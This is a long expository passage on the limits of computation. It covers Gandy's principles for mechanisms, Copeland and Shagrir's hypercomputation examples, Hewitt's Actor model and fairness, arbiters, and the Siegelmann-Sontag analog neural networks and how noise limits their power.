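The contrast between parallel brains and serial computers is also less sharp than it sounds because, as Piccinini notes, whether a system counts as serial depends on the level at which it is described. An ordinary computer may follow one instruction after another, but many components in its circuits switch at the same time, and he considers circuits the right level to compare with networks of neurons.

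### Gandy's principles

The lockstep method assumes a fixed number of units. A parallel machine might keep adding parts, with no limit on how many act at once. Turing's analysis of the clerk doesn't cover such a machine, because the clerk changes only a limited amount at each step. Gandy, who had been Turing's student, extended the analysis to these machines in a 1980 paper, *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms*. *An abstract model for parallel computations* (Sieg and Byrnes, 1999) explains that Turing derived his restrictions from the limits of human memory, whereas Gandy based his on physics.

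Gandy considered devices that are deterministic and discrete, meaning that they move in separate steps between clearly distinct states. Copeland and Shagrir (2007), in *Physical Computation*, summarise his four principles informally:

1. **Form of description.** A set of possible states and a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next describe the device.
2. **Limitation of hierarchy.** The parts of a state may have parts of their own, and so on, but only down to a fixed depth.
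3. **Unique reassembly.** Every state consists of basic parts of limited size and of a limited number of types, which fit together in only one way.
4. **Local causation.** Each part of the next state depends only on a limited part of the present state.

Local causation rests on the physical assumptions that the parts of a device have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. If a step lasts a billionth of a second, light covers about 30 centimetres, so what happens at a point during that step can depend only on parts within that distance. If no part is smaller than a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across, at most about 10¹⁷ parts fit into that space, however large the machine grows.

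Gandy proved that a device that satisfies all four principles computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute. The main idea is that a limited number of parts, of a limited number of types, can form only finitely many different neighbourhoods. A finite table with one entry for each kind of neighbourhood is therefore enough to describe how the machine changes, even if it grows forever. A Turing machine can store this table, go through the present state place by place, and look up what each neighbourhood produces. The new pieces overlap because the neighbourhoods do, and unique reassembly guarantees that they fit together in only one way.

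John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, is a simple example. It uses an infinite grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. All the cells update at once, and some patterns grow forever, so there is no limit on how many cells can change in one step. But each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. These nine cells have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, so a table with 512 entries contains the whole rule.

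A Turing machine can start with a list of the live cells. A dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead, so the machine has to check only the live cells and their neighbours. For three live cells in a horizontal row, that makes 15 cells. The two end cells have one live neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives. The cells directly above and below it have three each and come alive, so the row becomes a column.

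The Turing machine needs far more steps than the grid. A pattern spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction, so one that starts within 10 by 10 cells fits within 2,010 by 2,010 after a thousand steps. To simulate those steps, the Turing machine could need about 1.4 billion cell checks. The Game of Life can also imitate a universal Turing machine, so the two compute the same functions.

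Later work has extended Gandy's result. *A Category Theoretic Interpretation of Gandy’s Principles for Mechanisms* (2018) derives a similar theorem from more abstract axioms that don't depend on a particular way of representing states. In *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (2011), Arrighi and Dowek prove a quantum version. They interpret Gandy's physical assumptions as limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. Bekenstein's bound, if it holds, is a limit on density. Arrighi and Dowek point out that quantum theory as it stands could permit hypercomputation, so these limits are needed as extra assumptions.

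### Machines that escape the principles

Copeland and Shagrir accept Gandy's theorem but deny that every discrete, deterministic machine must obey his principles. Gandy himself had noticed that Newtonian machines are an exception, because Newton's physics has no speed limit. Such a machine could contain messengers that travel at any speed, or rigid rods of any length. A single step could then depend on parts at any distance, which violates his principle of local causation.

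In 2001, Brian Davies described another exception, which keeps a speed limit but has no smallest part. In his imaginary universe, matter has the same properties at every scale. A machine carries out one step of a program and then builds a smaller, faster machine to carry out the next. Like the accelerating Turing machine, the series can complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the program halts, the machine that ran the last step sends a signal back to the first machine. If no signal has arrived when the time is up, the first machine prints "does not halt".

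A third example, developed by Itamar Pitowsky, David Malament and Mark Hogarth, satisfies both of Gandy's physical assumptions. Einstein's equations have solutions in which one computer can travel along an endless path while every point on that path lies in the past of a place that a second computer reaches in, say, a minute. The first computer runs a program, forever if necessary, and sends a signal if the program stops. After a minute, the second computer can report whether the program ever stops.

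Copeland and Shagrir show that this pair of computers breaks the first principle, which requires each state to follow from the one before. When the program never stops, the traveller has no last step, so no state comes immediately before the answer "does not halt". Müller objected to the accelerating Turing machine on similar grounds. Copeland and Shagrir reply that the pair is still deterministic in physicists' usual sense, because its initial state fixes its final one. Whether our universe permits such a device depends on unsettled questions in general relativity.

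Gandy had also argued that significantly weakening any one of his principles would make every function calculable. Without local causation, for example, a single step could depend on the entire input, and the rule could pair every program with the correct answer about whether it stops. He seems to have thought this absurd. Copeland and Shagrir disagree. They hold that functions are computable only relative to a set of basic operations, and that a rich enough set makes any function computable. This is logically fair, but it leaves open whether any physical process performs those operations.

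None of these examples gets its power from many parts working at once, and none resembles a brain. Neurons don't build ever smaller neurons, and nerve impulses travel at roughly a hundred metres a second at most. The doubtful assumption for brains is that they are discrete, since the voltages in neurons appear to vary continuously. Gandy's 1980 theorem excludes analogue devices by definition.

### Parts without a common clock

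Gandy's devices, like McCulloch and Pitts's nets, move from one overall state to the next in synchronised steps. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* reports that the brain has no apparent mechanism for synchronising all its neurons, and that distributing the clock signal in modern chips can take 20–45% of the power. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki has called the brain "a massively asynchronous organ" (quoted in *Modeling the Synchronization of Multimodal Perceptions*).

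Without a clock, the result can depend on which part acts first. If A is on, B is off, and each copies the other, both end up off when A acts first and on when B does. If they always act at the same moment, they swap states forever. One starting state has several possible futures, as in a nondeterministic machine.

If only the order of events varies, the possible runs form a tree with finitely many branches at each point, and a Turing machine can search this tree level by level as before. The search finds everything that could happen within a given number of steps, but it doesn't determine which will happen. The tree also includes runs in which some unit never gets a turn, and ruling these out requires a further assumption, called fairness.

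A network without a common clock can still get a definite result if each part waits for its slower neighbours. Katsuhiko Nakamura worked out how to do this for cellular automata, which are grids of cells like the Game of Life. *Asynchronism in Cellular Automata* (2025) reports his result that a rule with d states per cell can run without a clock if each cell is given 3d² states. Each cell stores its present state, its previous state, and a count that goes 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. It updates only when none of its neighbours is behind it. If a neighbour is one step ahead, the cell uses that neighbour's previous state. Neighbours are never more than one step apart, so three count values are enough to show whether a neighbour is behind, level or ahead.

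For the Game of Life, this makes 3 × 2² = 12 states per cell. As long as every cell keeps getting turns, each goes through the same states as it would with a shared clock, whatever order the cells act in. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) adds a three-state clock to each cell of a network for the same purpose. The network then exactly reproduces Rule 110, whatever order its cells act in. Rule 110 is a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can imitate any Turing machine.

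Similar methods work for models that are closer to neurons. Hitron and Parter (2019), in *Counting to Ten with Two Fingers*, showed how to convert any synchronised network of model spiking neurons into one that tolerates arbitrary delays in its connections, with few extra neurons and little extra time. Lee, Adachi and colleagues (2004), in *Delay-insensitive computation in asynchronous cellular automata*, presented a method that tolerates delays directly, which is more efficient than forcing the parts into step. A network without a clock can therefore be as powerful as one with a clock.

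### Two machines and an uncomputable timetable

Could the lack of a clock make a network more powerful? The textbook method for simulating several machines on one is to carry out a step of each in turn. In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan (1999) point out that this method assumes the machines are synchronized. They give an example in which the method fails, and credit the observation to the philosopher Aaron Sloman.

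Suppose two Turing machines write digits on a shared tape, each always using the next free square and never changing a digit already there. Each machine has a timing function, which gives the number of moments between its nth operation and the next. If both timing functions are computable, a universal machine can calculate which machine writes next, even though the two are out of step. If either function is uncomputable, the digits on the tape may form a sequence that no Turing machine can produce.

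In Copeland and Shagrir's example, one machine prints only 1s and the other prints only 0s on a shared tape. Their timing depends on a numbered list of all Turing machines, each started on a blank tape. If the nth machine on the list eventually halts, a single 0 follows the nth 1; otherwise, another 1 follows. For example, if the first, third and fourth machines halt and the second doesn't, the shared tape begins 1011010. To find out whether the millionth machine halts, one would only have to wait for the millionth 1 and look at the next digit.

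The two printers can write an uncomputable sequence only because their timing is uncomputable. If their timing were computable, a Turing machine could produce everything they write. A single machine that does one thing at a time could print the same sequence, 1011010 and so on, if the uncomputable timetable were written on an extra tape for it to read. The timetable acts as an oracle, and running two machines at once adds no further power.

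Copeland and Shagrir would agree about the source, since they present the example as a universe with uncomputability built into its laws. They suggest that one machine's timing might depend on where someone places it. Gandy's framework could represent the timetable only as part of the device's initial state, which would then have no finite description. Copeland and Shagrir's example still shows that a proof about parallel machines needs a timing assumption that textbooks seldom state.

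If either printer may go next at every step, the possible orders form a tree in which every endless sequence of 0s and 1s is a path, including the one that answers the halting problem. A Turing machine can list the beginnings of all these paths, but it has no general way to tell which ones belong to that sequence. Random delays don't select it either, because, like coin tosses, they would give a different sequence on each run.

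A brain would therefore need delays that reliably followed a suitable uncomputable pattern. Even then, if the brain is a discrete machine with a bounded number of states, a Turing machine with a large enough table could in principle reproduce its behaviour. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland (1997) accepts this about all such machines, but replies that there may be no way to fill in the table except by running the machine being reproduced. The best explanation of that machine might then be that, with unlimited resources, it would compute a function that no Turing machine can.

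This is the same kind of idealisation as saying that a person with limited memory can multiply. It is legitimate if there is independent evidence for the rule, as there is when a person multiplies longer numbers on paper. Nobody has comparable evidence about delays between neurons. These delays are known to depend on factors such as the length, thickness and insulation of the nerve fibre, none of which gives any reason to expect an uncomputable timetable.

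## 1973–1989: Processes certain to finish but with no limit on the delay

Copeland and Sylvan's two machines compute more than a Turing machine only if their delays follow a particular uncomputable schedule. A weaker assumption is that every delay ends, though nobody can say in advance how long it will last. Under this guarantee, which theorists call fairness, a process or message that is always waiting eventually gets its turn. Fairness is the basis of the strongest formal case that concurrent systems can do something Turing machines cannot.

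The case comes from the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, who introduced the Actor model with Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger in 1973. In this model, a computation consists of independent units called Actors, which affect one another only by sending messages. According to Hewitt's *Actor Model of Computation* (2010), an Actor that receives a message can send messages to Actors whose addresses it has, create new Actors, and decide how to handle its next message. Messages can arrive in any order. Agha's *Actors* (1985) adds the guarantee that the mail system eventually delivers every message. It also lists animal brains among the natural systems that exploit concurrency.

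### A counter that always stops

Hewitt's standard example is an Actor that counts up from 0 until a message stops it. Someone sends it the messages "go" and "stop" at the same moment.

- When "go" arrives, the Actor adds one to its count and sends itself another "go".
- When "stop" arrives, the Actor returns its count and ignores every later "go".

If "stop" arrives first, the Actor returns 0. If three "go" messages arrive before it, the Actor returns 3. "Stop" is certain to arrive, so the Actor always returns a number. But "stop" can take any length of time to arrive, so that number can be any whole number. This combination of a certain end and infinitely many possible results is called unbounded nondeterminism.

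A nondeterministic Turing machine can't match it. Such a machine can keep choosing between "add one" and "stop", and can therefore return any number, but one of its possible runs chooses "add one" every time and never ends. Gordon Plotkin showed in 1976 that a cleverer design would not help. His argument uses a result about trees called König's lemma. Take any nondeterministic machine that starts on a blank tape and halts on every run:

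1. Draw its possible runs as a tree, with a branch for each choice. The machine's rule table is finite, so only finitely many branches leave each point.
2. Suppose the tree has infinitely many points. Since only finitely many branches leave the starting point, at least one of them has infinitely many points beyond it. Follow that branch to the next point.
3. The same reasoning applies there, and at the point after that, so the path never ends.
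4. An endless path is a run that never halts, which contradicts the assumption. The tree is therefore finite, and so is the number of possible outputs, which means that one of them is the largest.

The tree for Hewitt's Actor has an endless branch, on which "go" follows "go" forever. In *Hypercomputation*, Ord (2002) reports William Clinger's reply to Plotkin: every point on this branch belongs to some run that stops, and no run has to follow the branch all the way. König's lemma proves only that the branch exists. For a nondeterministic Turing machine, every branch is a possible run by definition, but in the Actor model the guarantee of delivery excludes this branch as a possible run.

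The same pattern appears when a program merges two streams of symbols fairly, so that each symbol from either stream eventually comes out. If one stream is an endless row of 1s and the other holds a single 0, the merged stream must eventually include the 0, but any finite number of 1s can come before it.

Hewitt attributed the difference to the lack of a global state. He argued that a Turing machine chooses its next overall state, whereas an Actor system settles each order of arrival locally while activity continues elsewhere. Clinger's *Foundations of Actor Semantics* (1981) weakens this explanation. Clinger showed that the most general form of the model's laws about the order of events is equivalent to requiring that the events could occur in a single global time. An observer could therefore place the whole computation on one timeline, and the counter would still have no largest result,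 because the difference comes from the guarantee of delivery.

### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that nobody could build a system that was certain to finish but had no limit on its delay. In his 1976 book *A Discipline of Programming*, he argued that a machine told to set a variable to any positive integer would have to choose among infinitely many possibilities in a finite time. His rule for proving that a loop ends also required a limit on the number of steps, fixed before the loop begins.

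Boom (1978), in *A Weaker Precondition for Loops*, answered that the rule was at fault. Suppose a program picks any positive integer and then subtracts one repeatedly until it reaches 0. It always stops, but no limit set at the start covers every choice. Boom measured progress with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. The measure can start at ω, the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. If the program picks 17, the measure drops from ω to 17, then to 16, 15 and so on. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the program must stop. Starting at ω means only that the possible running times have no maximum.

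Boom also denied that the idea needs special hardware. A designer may write "page size: any positive integer" in an early draft of a program and pick the number later. This is a good defence of the notation, but it does not affect Dijkstra's claim about machines, because the designer has chosen the number by the time the program runs.

In *Position Paper on "Fairness"* (1987), Dijkstra called the guarantee of fairness void because nobody could ever detect a breach. He considered a program that may print any number of 0s before it prints a 1 and stops. Fairness obliges the machine's builder to make sure that the 1 eventually comes. If the machine prints only 0s, the customer can never rule out that a 1 is still to come. If it always prints the 1 immediately, the customer can't complain either, because the program is allowed to print no 0s.

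Schneider and Lamport (1988) replied in *Another Position Paper on Fairness* that the same argument would make it meaningless to require that a program stops, since watching a program for a finite time can't show that it will never stop either. Leslie Lamport also wrote a parody, *EWD 1013*, which repeats Dijkstra's paper with "termination" in place of "fairness". He showed it only to a couple of friends at the time because he was afraid of giving offence.

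They are right that fairness is meaningful. People usually show that a program stops by studying its text, and they can show that a scheduler (the part of a system that decides which process runs next) is fair in the same way. The assumption is also useful, because a programmer who assumes only fairness can prove that a program works whatever the processors' relative speeds are. According to Apt, Pnueli and Stavi, fairness captures the fact that one processor may be any number of times faster than another, but never infinitely faster.

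But the schedulers people build tend to limit the delay as well as being fair. One that serves ten processes in rotation never makes any of them wait more than nine turns. In *Fairness in Parallel Programs*, Olderog and Apt first describe a scheduler that sets variables to arbitrary whole numbers, then replace these arbitrary choices with definite ones to get a scheduler that can run. The finished scheduler is fair, but if its definite choices limit the delay, it no longer has unbounded nondeterminism. Dijkstra asked in 1976 whether a machine could guarantee that the delay would end without setting a limit on its length.

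### Circuits that cannot decide by a deadline

Hewitt thought that computers already contained such machines in the form of arbiters, which are circuits that decide between two alternatives, such as which of two signals arrived first. A computer needs an arbiter whenever a signal from outside, such as a key press, may arrive at any moment during the computer's cycle.

No arbiter can be guaranteed to decide within a fixed time. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, derives this from continuity and names it after the ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Suppose a circuit gives 0 volts if signal A clearly came first and 5 volts if signal B did. For any deadline, if the voltage at that moment depends continuously on the gap between the signals, some gap must produce 2.5 volts, which doesn't indicate either signal. Designing the circuit to pick A whenever it is undecided doesn't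 help, because it must then decide whether it is undecided.

*Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* (Branicky, 1993) gives a formal proof and shows that the best possible arbiter needs time of order ln(1/ε) for signals ε seconds apart. Each tenfold reduction in the gap therefore adds about the same amount of time. For example, if the imbalance in a circuit doubled every nanosecond, the circuit could still be undecided after 100 nanoseconds only if the initial imbalance were at most about one part in 10³⁰. Lamport notes that the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so engineers can make failures negligible by allowing a little longer.

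Arbiters therefore have no maximum delay, as Hewitt said, but they aren't guaranteed to settle eventually, which he also needed. If a gap eventually leads to a clear answer of "A", so does every gap close enough to it, and the same is true for "B". The two groups can't cover the whole range of gaps, because a gap at the boundary of either group belongs to neither. At such a gap the circuit never settles, like a ball balanced on a knife edge. Nobody could set up that exact gap on purpose, and noise would soon upset the balance. This is a good reason to expect an answer with probability one, which is weaker than a guarantee.

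Hewitt's other example was email, which a server can store for any length of time before delivering it. But email also gets lost. In his 2010 account, Hewitt describes delivery as "best efforts" and writes that nobody can guarantee a message will be received. If the "stop" message can be lost, the counting Actor may count forever.

### A fair machine that accepts exactly the programs that halt

Spaan, Torenvliet and van Emde Boas (1988), in *Nondeterminism, Fairness and a Fundamental Analogy*, a report that became a journal article in 1989, applied fairness to the halting problem. Ord describes their construction. The machine receives a program together with its input and does the following:

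1. Start with n = 0. Repeatedly choose between adding 1 to n and going on to step 2.
2. Simulate the program for n steps.
3. If the program has stopped by then, accept. Otherwise, reject.

Under the fairness condition, the machine cannot choose "add 1" forever, so every run ends. Like other nondeterministic machines, it accepts if at least one run accepts.

| Program | Run with n = 12 | Run with n = 49 | Run with n = 50 | Run with n = 1,000 | Machine as a whole |
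|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops after 50 steps | reject | reject | accept | accept | accepts |
| never stops | reject | reject | reject | reject | rejects |

The fair machine always stops and accepts exactly the programs that halt. No nondeterministic Turing machine can do both. If one did, its possible runs on each program would form a finite tree, by König's lemma, and an ordinary Turing machine could solve the halting problem by searching the whole tree.

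But nobody could use the fair machine to find out whether a program halts. If a run accepts, the program does halt, but the user could have learned this by running the program for n steps. If a run rejects, the program has not stopped within n steps but might still stop later. Any finite number of rejections leaves the same doubt, because the final column of the table depends on infinitely many runs. Ord points out that carrying out all the runs in parallel doesn't help either, because although each run ends, there is never a moment when all of them have ended.

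An ordinary Turing machine can also accept every set of programs that the fair machine accepts. It can find any accepting run with the usual level-by-level search. The only difference is that the ordinary machine searches forever when no accepting run exists.

Swapping the answers in step 3 does not give a test for programs that never halt either. The new machine would also accept a program that stops after 50 steps, because the run with n = 12 would accept it. It would accept every program that takes at least one step. Ord finds this peculiar, since real machines can normally use each other's outputs, and he thinks it highly implausible that the limit of physical computation lies at exactly this level.

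Clinger and Hewitt themselves have emphasised that Actors compute only functions that Turing machines can compute. To compute a function, an Actor system must return the right value whatever order its messages arrive in. If each Actor follows computable rules, a Turing machine can therefore pick one order, such as always delivering the oldest message first, and simulate the system until it returns that value.

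The counting Actor doesn't compute a function, because it can return 3 on one run and 3,000 on the next. Hewitt's claim about it is correct but concerns expressive power, meaning the behaviours a formalism can describe directly. A nondeterministic Turing machine cannot both always stop and be able to return any whole number, but an Actor system with guaranteed delivery can.

### Checking that a fair program stops

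Fairness makes it much harder to check whether a program always stops. By König's lemma, an ordinary nondeterministic program that stops on every run has a longest run. Checking that it always stops therefore means checking whether some number of steps is enough for all its runs, which is a question about whole numbers and no harder than the halting problem. A fair program that always stops may have no longest run, so one has to check whether every infinite sequence of choices breaks the fairness condition.

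Fairness increases the difficulty even for Petri nets, a model of concurrency weaker than Turing machines. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens, and each event removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. An algorithm can tell whether a net can run forever, but H. Carstensen proved that no algorithm can tell whether a net can run forever fairly.

*Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024), a survey of the field, also describes how Rodney Howell, Louis Rosier and Hsu-Chun Yen compared 24 definitions of fairness. Under the standard definition, the problem is complete for the first level of the analytical hierarchy, which makes it far harder than the halting problem. Even a machine with an oracle for the halting problem could not solve it, nor could a machine with an oracle for *that* machine's halting problem, and so on for any finite number of repetitions. But under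 one variant, called ∞-fairness, the problem becomes decidable again.

*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) shows that the task is at least as hard for programs that also toss coins, where the question is whether a program stops with probability one under every fair scheduler. These results concern the difficulty of checking the programs, which may themselves do nothing more than count.

### The same counter with a coin

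Suppose the counter tosses a fair coin instead of waiting for a message. On heads it adds one, and on tails it returns the count. It returns 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, and n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Any whole number is possible, and the counter stops with probability one. An endless run of heads is still a branch of its tree, but has probability zero, whereas the fairness assumption rules out the endless branch of the counter that waits for a message.

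A coin can also replace fairness in the halting machine. The machine then accepts a program that stops after 50 steps only if the first 50 tosses are all heads, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ runs. It never accepts a program that never stops. This does not contradict the 1956 theorem about machines with coins, because that theorem applies to machines that give the right answer more than half the time.

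The coin has the practical advantage that it can be tested statistically. Dijkstra's example was a roulette wheel, which no test can prove unbiased, although a long enough series of spins can make a bias very likely or very unlikely. If a coin is supposed to decide when Dijkstra's program prints its 1, a hundred 0s in a row are overwhelming evidence that something is wrong, because a fair coin would produce them less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. The same hundred 0s are no evidence against a scheduler that is guaranteed only to be fair, since fairness sets no limit on the delay.

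### What could guarantee delivery in a brain

For a brain to have unbounded nondeterminism, some signal in it would have to be certain to arrive but have no limit on its delay. The obvious mechanisms meet at most one of these conditions. An impulse moving at half a metre a second, about as slow as nerve fibres get, covers two metres in four seconds. If it arrives at all, the length of the fibre limits its delay. If a synapse fails at random and the sending neuron keeps repeating its message, the delay has no limit, but the message arrives with probability one, as with the coin, which is weaker than certainty.

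If a system with finite memory has N possible states, receives nothing from outside and delivers a particular message on every run its rules allow, it must do so within N steps. Otherwise it could return to an earlier state before delivery and repeat the same steps forever. A finite brain can therefore guarantee delivery with no limit on the delay only if something other than its own rules prevents endless loops. It would also run out of room for the count kept by Hewitt's Actor, which can return any whole number only because its memory, like a Turing machine's tape, has no limit.

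*Finitary Fairness* proposes a weaker guarantee that suits neurons better. It covers every fair scheduler with finitely many states, as well as processors whose speeds stay within fixed limits, whatever those limits are. Under this assumption, induction on the whole numbers is enough to prove that a program stops, without Boom's ordinals.

Measuring signal delays could not show that a brain has the stronger kind of fairness. If the longest delay among a million recorded signals between two neurons were 900 milliseconds, the limit could be one second or one hour, or there could be no limit. A signal that had not yet arrived might be late or lost. The evidence would have to come from a theory of the mechanism, and no known mechanism in neurons suggests that signals are guaranteed to arrive but with no limit on the delay.

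Decisions are perhaps the closest thing in a brain to Hewitt's arbiters. Lamport suggests that perception involves this kind of decision, since it sorts a continuous range of light patterns into categories such as chairs, tables and dogs. He also wonders whether some drivers die at level crossings because they can't decide in time whether to cross, though he has no evidence that this has happened.

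In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls looking for the effect in psychology and finding a paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. The paper's formula fitted the measurements perfectly and made the time infinite when the alternatives were exactly equal. But the psychologist drew a curve with a finite maximum through the same points, without mentioning that it differed from the formula. The measurements could not have shown which was right, because no experimenter can present two perfectly equal alternatives and wait forever for an answer.

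## 1991 onwards: Neurons with continuous values, and what noise does to them

Lamport's arbiters get stuck because a voltage can take every value between 0 and 5. Most of the earlier machines, from McCulloch and Pitts's nets to Gandy's devices, have clearly separate states. A single number between 0 and 1 can have infinitely many digits, so if a neuron's activity could take any such value exactly, one neuron could hold the whole contents of a Turing machine's tape.

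In his 1950 paper, Turing considered the objection that nervous systems are continuous. He granted that they are, and added that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He replied with an example from his imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator asks a differential analyser, a continuous machine for solving equations, for the value of π, its answer will be slightly off. A digital computer can give the same impression by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

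This is a good reply for any device whose answers are imprecise, but it doesn't cover a continuous machine that works exactly.

### A tape inside a fraction

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag began publishing on networks whose neurons hold exact continuous values in 1991. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) describes a network with a fixed number of neurons that all update together. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant. The total becomes the neuron's new value, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1.

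To imitate a Turing machine, they split its tape at the head into two stacks, where only the top symbol of each can be accessed. When the head moves one square, a symbol moves from one stack to the other. Each stack is encoded as a single base-4 fraction q, in which the digit 1 stands for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The first digit after the point is the top of the stack.

| Operation | Calculation | New value of q | In base 4 |
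|---|---|---|---|
| start with an empty stack | | 0 | 0 |
| put 1 on | q/4 + 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| put 0 on | q/4 + 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.13 |
| put 1 on | q/4 + 3/4 | 55/64 | 0.313 |
| take 1 off | 4q − 3 | 7/16 | 0.13 |

To read the top symbol, a neuron calculates 4q − 2. For 55/64, the total is about 1.44, which becomes 1, and for 7/16 it is −0.25, which becomes 0. This works because the digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between values of q below 1/2, where the top symbol is 0, and values of at least 3/4, where it is 1. Ordinary binary has no such gap, so a neuron whose output changes gradually couldn't reliably distinguish 0.0111111 from 0.1.

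The remaining neurons act as the rule table. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine, and that the network takes about four steps for each step of the Turing machine. All the weights are ordinary fractions, so a Turing machine can also simulate the network, and the two compute the same functions. Because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether a given neuron in such a network will ever take the value 0. With on-off neurons and no input, one can find out by running the network until a state repeats.

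A fixed number of neurons can therefore have unlimited memory, provided their values are exact. If a voltage represented q on a scale of 100 millivolts, changing the fifth symbol in the stack would shift the voltage by 0.2 millivolts, and changing the thirtieth would shift it by less than a millionth of a billionth of a millivolt.

### Weights that already contain the answers

The network becomes more powerful than a Turing machine if even one of its weights can be any real number. Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks*, proved that such networks can recognise every set of strings whatever, computable or not. A simplified construction shows why:

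1. Put all strings of 0s and 1s in a numbered list, and choose any set of them.
2. Give the network a weight whose nth base-4 digit is 3 if the nth string is in the set and 1 if it isn't.
3. When the nth string arrives, load the weight into a stack, take off n − 1 digits and read the next one.

If the set consists of the programs that stop, the network solves the halting problem. It may have to work through about two million digits for a string of twenty symbols, and each further symbol doubles that number. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that almost every set of strings needs exponential time on such a network.

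If the running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, the networks recognise the class P/poly. This class contains the sets that a Turing machine could recognise under the same limit if it were given advice that depends only on the input's length. In the construction, the weight contains a circuit design for every input length, written in base 9, and the network extracts the right design and runs it. P/poly still includes uncomputable sets. *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (Siegelmann 1995) gives the example of a halting problem in which a row of n 1s stands for the nth program. There is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice for each length is enough.

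The logician Martin Davis thought all this "quite misleading". Davis (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, wrote that "non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs". A real number can encode any set of whole numbers, so a network whose weight can be any real number can produce any such set. If every weight is a computable real number, such as 1/π or the square root of one half, the network computes only computable functions. Davis is right that the extra power comes from the non-computable weight, which is an oracle, like the bias of Ord and Kieu's coin, and the neurons only look things up in it.

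Siegelmann and Sontag instead saw the weights as physical quantities, such as electrical resistance or the stiffness of a spring. Such a quantity may not be a computable number, and nobody may be able to measure it exactly, but it still affects what the system does. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, makes the same argument about slight differences between biological neurons. That's a fair point, but a constant that nobody chose, like a coin's bias, would almost certainly encode nothing useful, and its later digits take a long time to affect the result. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that what a network does in T steps depends only on the first T digits of its weights, up to a constant factor, so a network with suitable ordinary fractions as weights gives exactly the same answers within that time.

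No series of tests could therefore reveal the extra power, because any finite output is also the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences, as Davis points out in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006). This is a serious problem for experiments like the one Younger (2017) describes, in which he and his colleagues built an optical network called OpticARNN and tested it for "super-Turing capability". Good results could show that the device was fast or accurate, but showing that it was more powerful than a Turing machine would require a well-confirmed theory that its components had exact, uncomputable values.

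### Fixed noise leaves finitely many states

Siegelmann and Sontag pointed out that, for any running time, a small enough error won't affect the answer. But the allowable error shrinks exponentially as the running time grows, and the noise in a physical component doesn't shrink as calculations get longer.

Suppose a neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, and noise shifts it by up to 0.01 either way at each step. If the network uses only the values 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, their noisy versions don't overlap. Each neuron then has 51 usable values and stores about 5.7 bits. Ten such neurons have about 10¹⁷ combinations, which is a large but finite number. Greater precision is also an inefficient way to add memory. Making the noise in one neuron a thousand times smaller would add about ten bits, while adding two more neurons of the original kind would add about eleven.

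Mike Casey argued in 1996 that networks with noise of limited size, if they must never give a wrong answer, can do only what finite automata do. His conclusion was correct, but his proof contained an error. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (journal version 1998), traced it to his assumption that a closed, bounded region has room for only finitely many separate pieces that each have some width. The interval from 0 to 1 has room for infinitely many, such as 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on.

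Maass and Orponen gave a valid proof of a more general theorem. The network may make mistakes, as long as its probability of giving the right answer exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The neurons' values must stay within fixed limits, and the noise must spread each state over a range of others, with probabilities that vary smoothly except at a limited number of boundaries. Under these conditions, a network recognises only regular languages, however small the noise, however exact the weights and however long the network runs. The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons.

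The proof extends Rabin's argument about probabilistic automata, in which strings that need different answers must leave the machine with clearly different probability distributions over its states. A continuous network has infinitely many possible states, but noise blurs the distributions, removing details much finer than the noise itself. In a bounded region, only finitely many blurred distributions can differ clearly from one another. As in Rabin's proof, a finite automaton needs only one state for each.

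Maass and Orponen showed that for every regular language, there is a network that recognises it without mistakes as long as the noise stays below a certain size. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, which Siegelmann later co-wrote, extends the negative result by proving that a broader class of noisy systems also recognises only regular languages.

Trained networks show something similar. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) found that noise during training pushed artificial neurons towards values that were almost fully on or off. The neurons' activity formed clusters that matched the states of a finite automaton, and the networks returned to these clusters after small disturbances.

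### Noise that can reach any value

Noise with a maximum size is convenient for proofs, but scientists often assume Gaussian noise (the bell curve), in which shifts of any size are possible, though large ones are very rare. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, whose longer version appeared in 1999, proved that such noise makes networks weaker than finite automata. On strings beyond a certain length, a network's answer can depend only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, as in the automata Rabin had studied, in which every transition is possible. The network therefore can't recognise the strings that begin with 0, which a finite automaton can recognise by remembering the first symbol.

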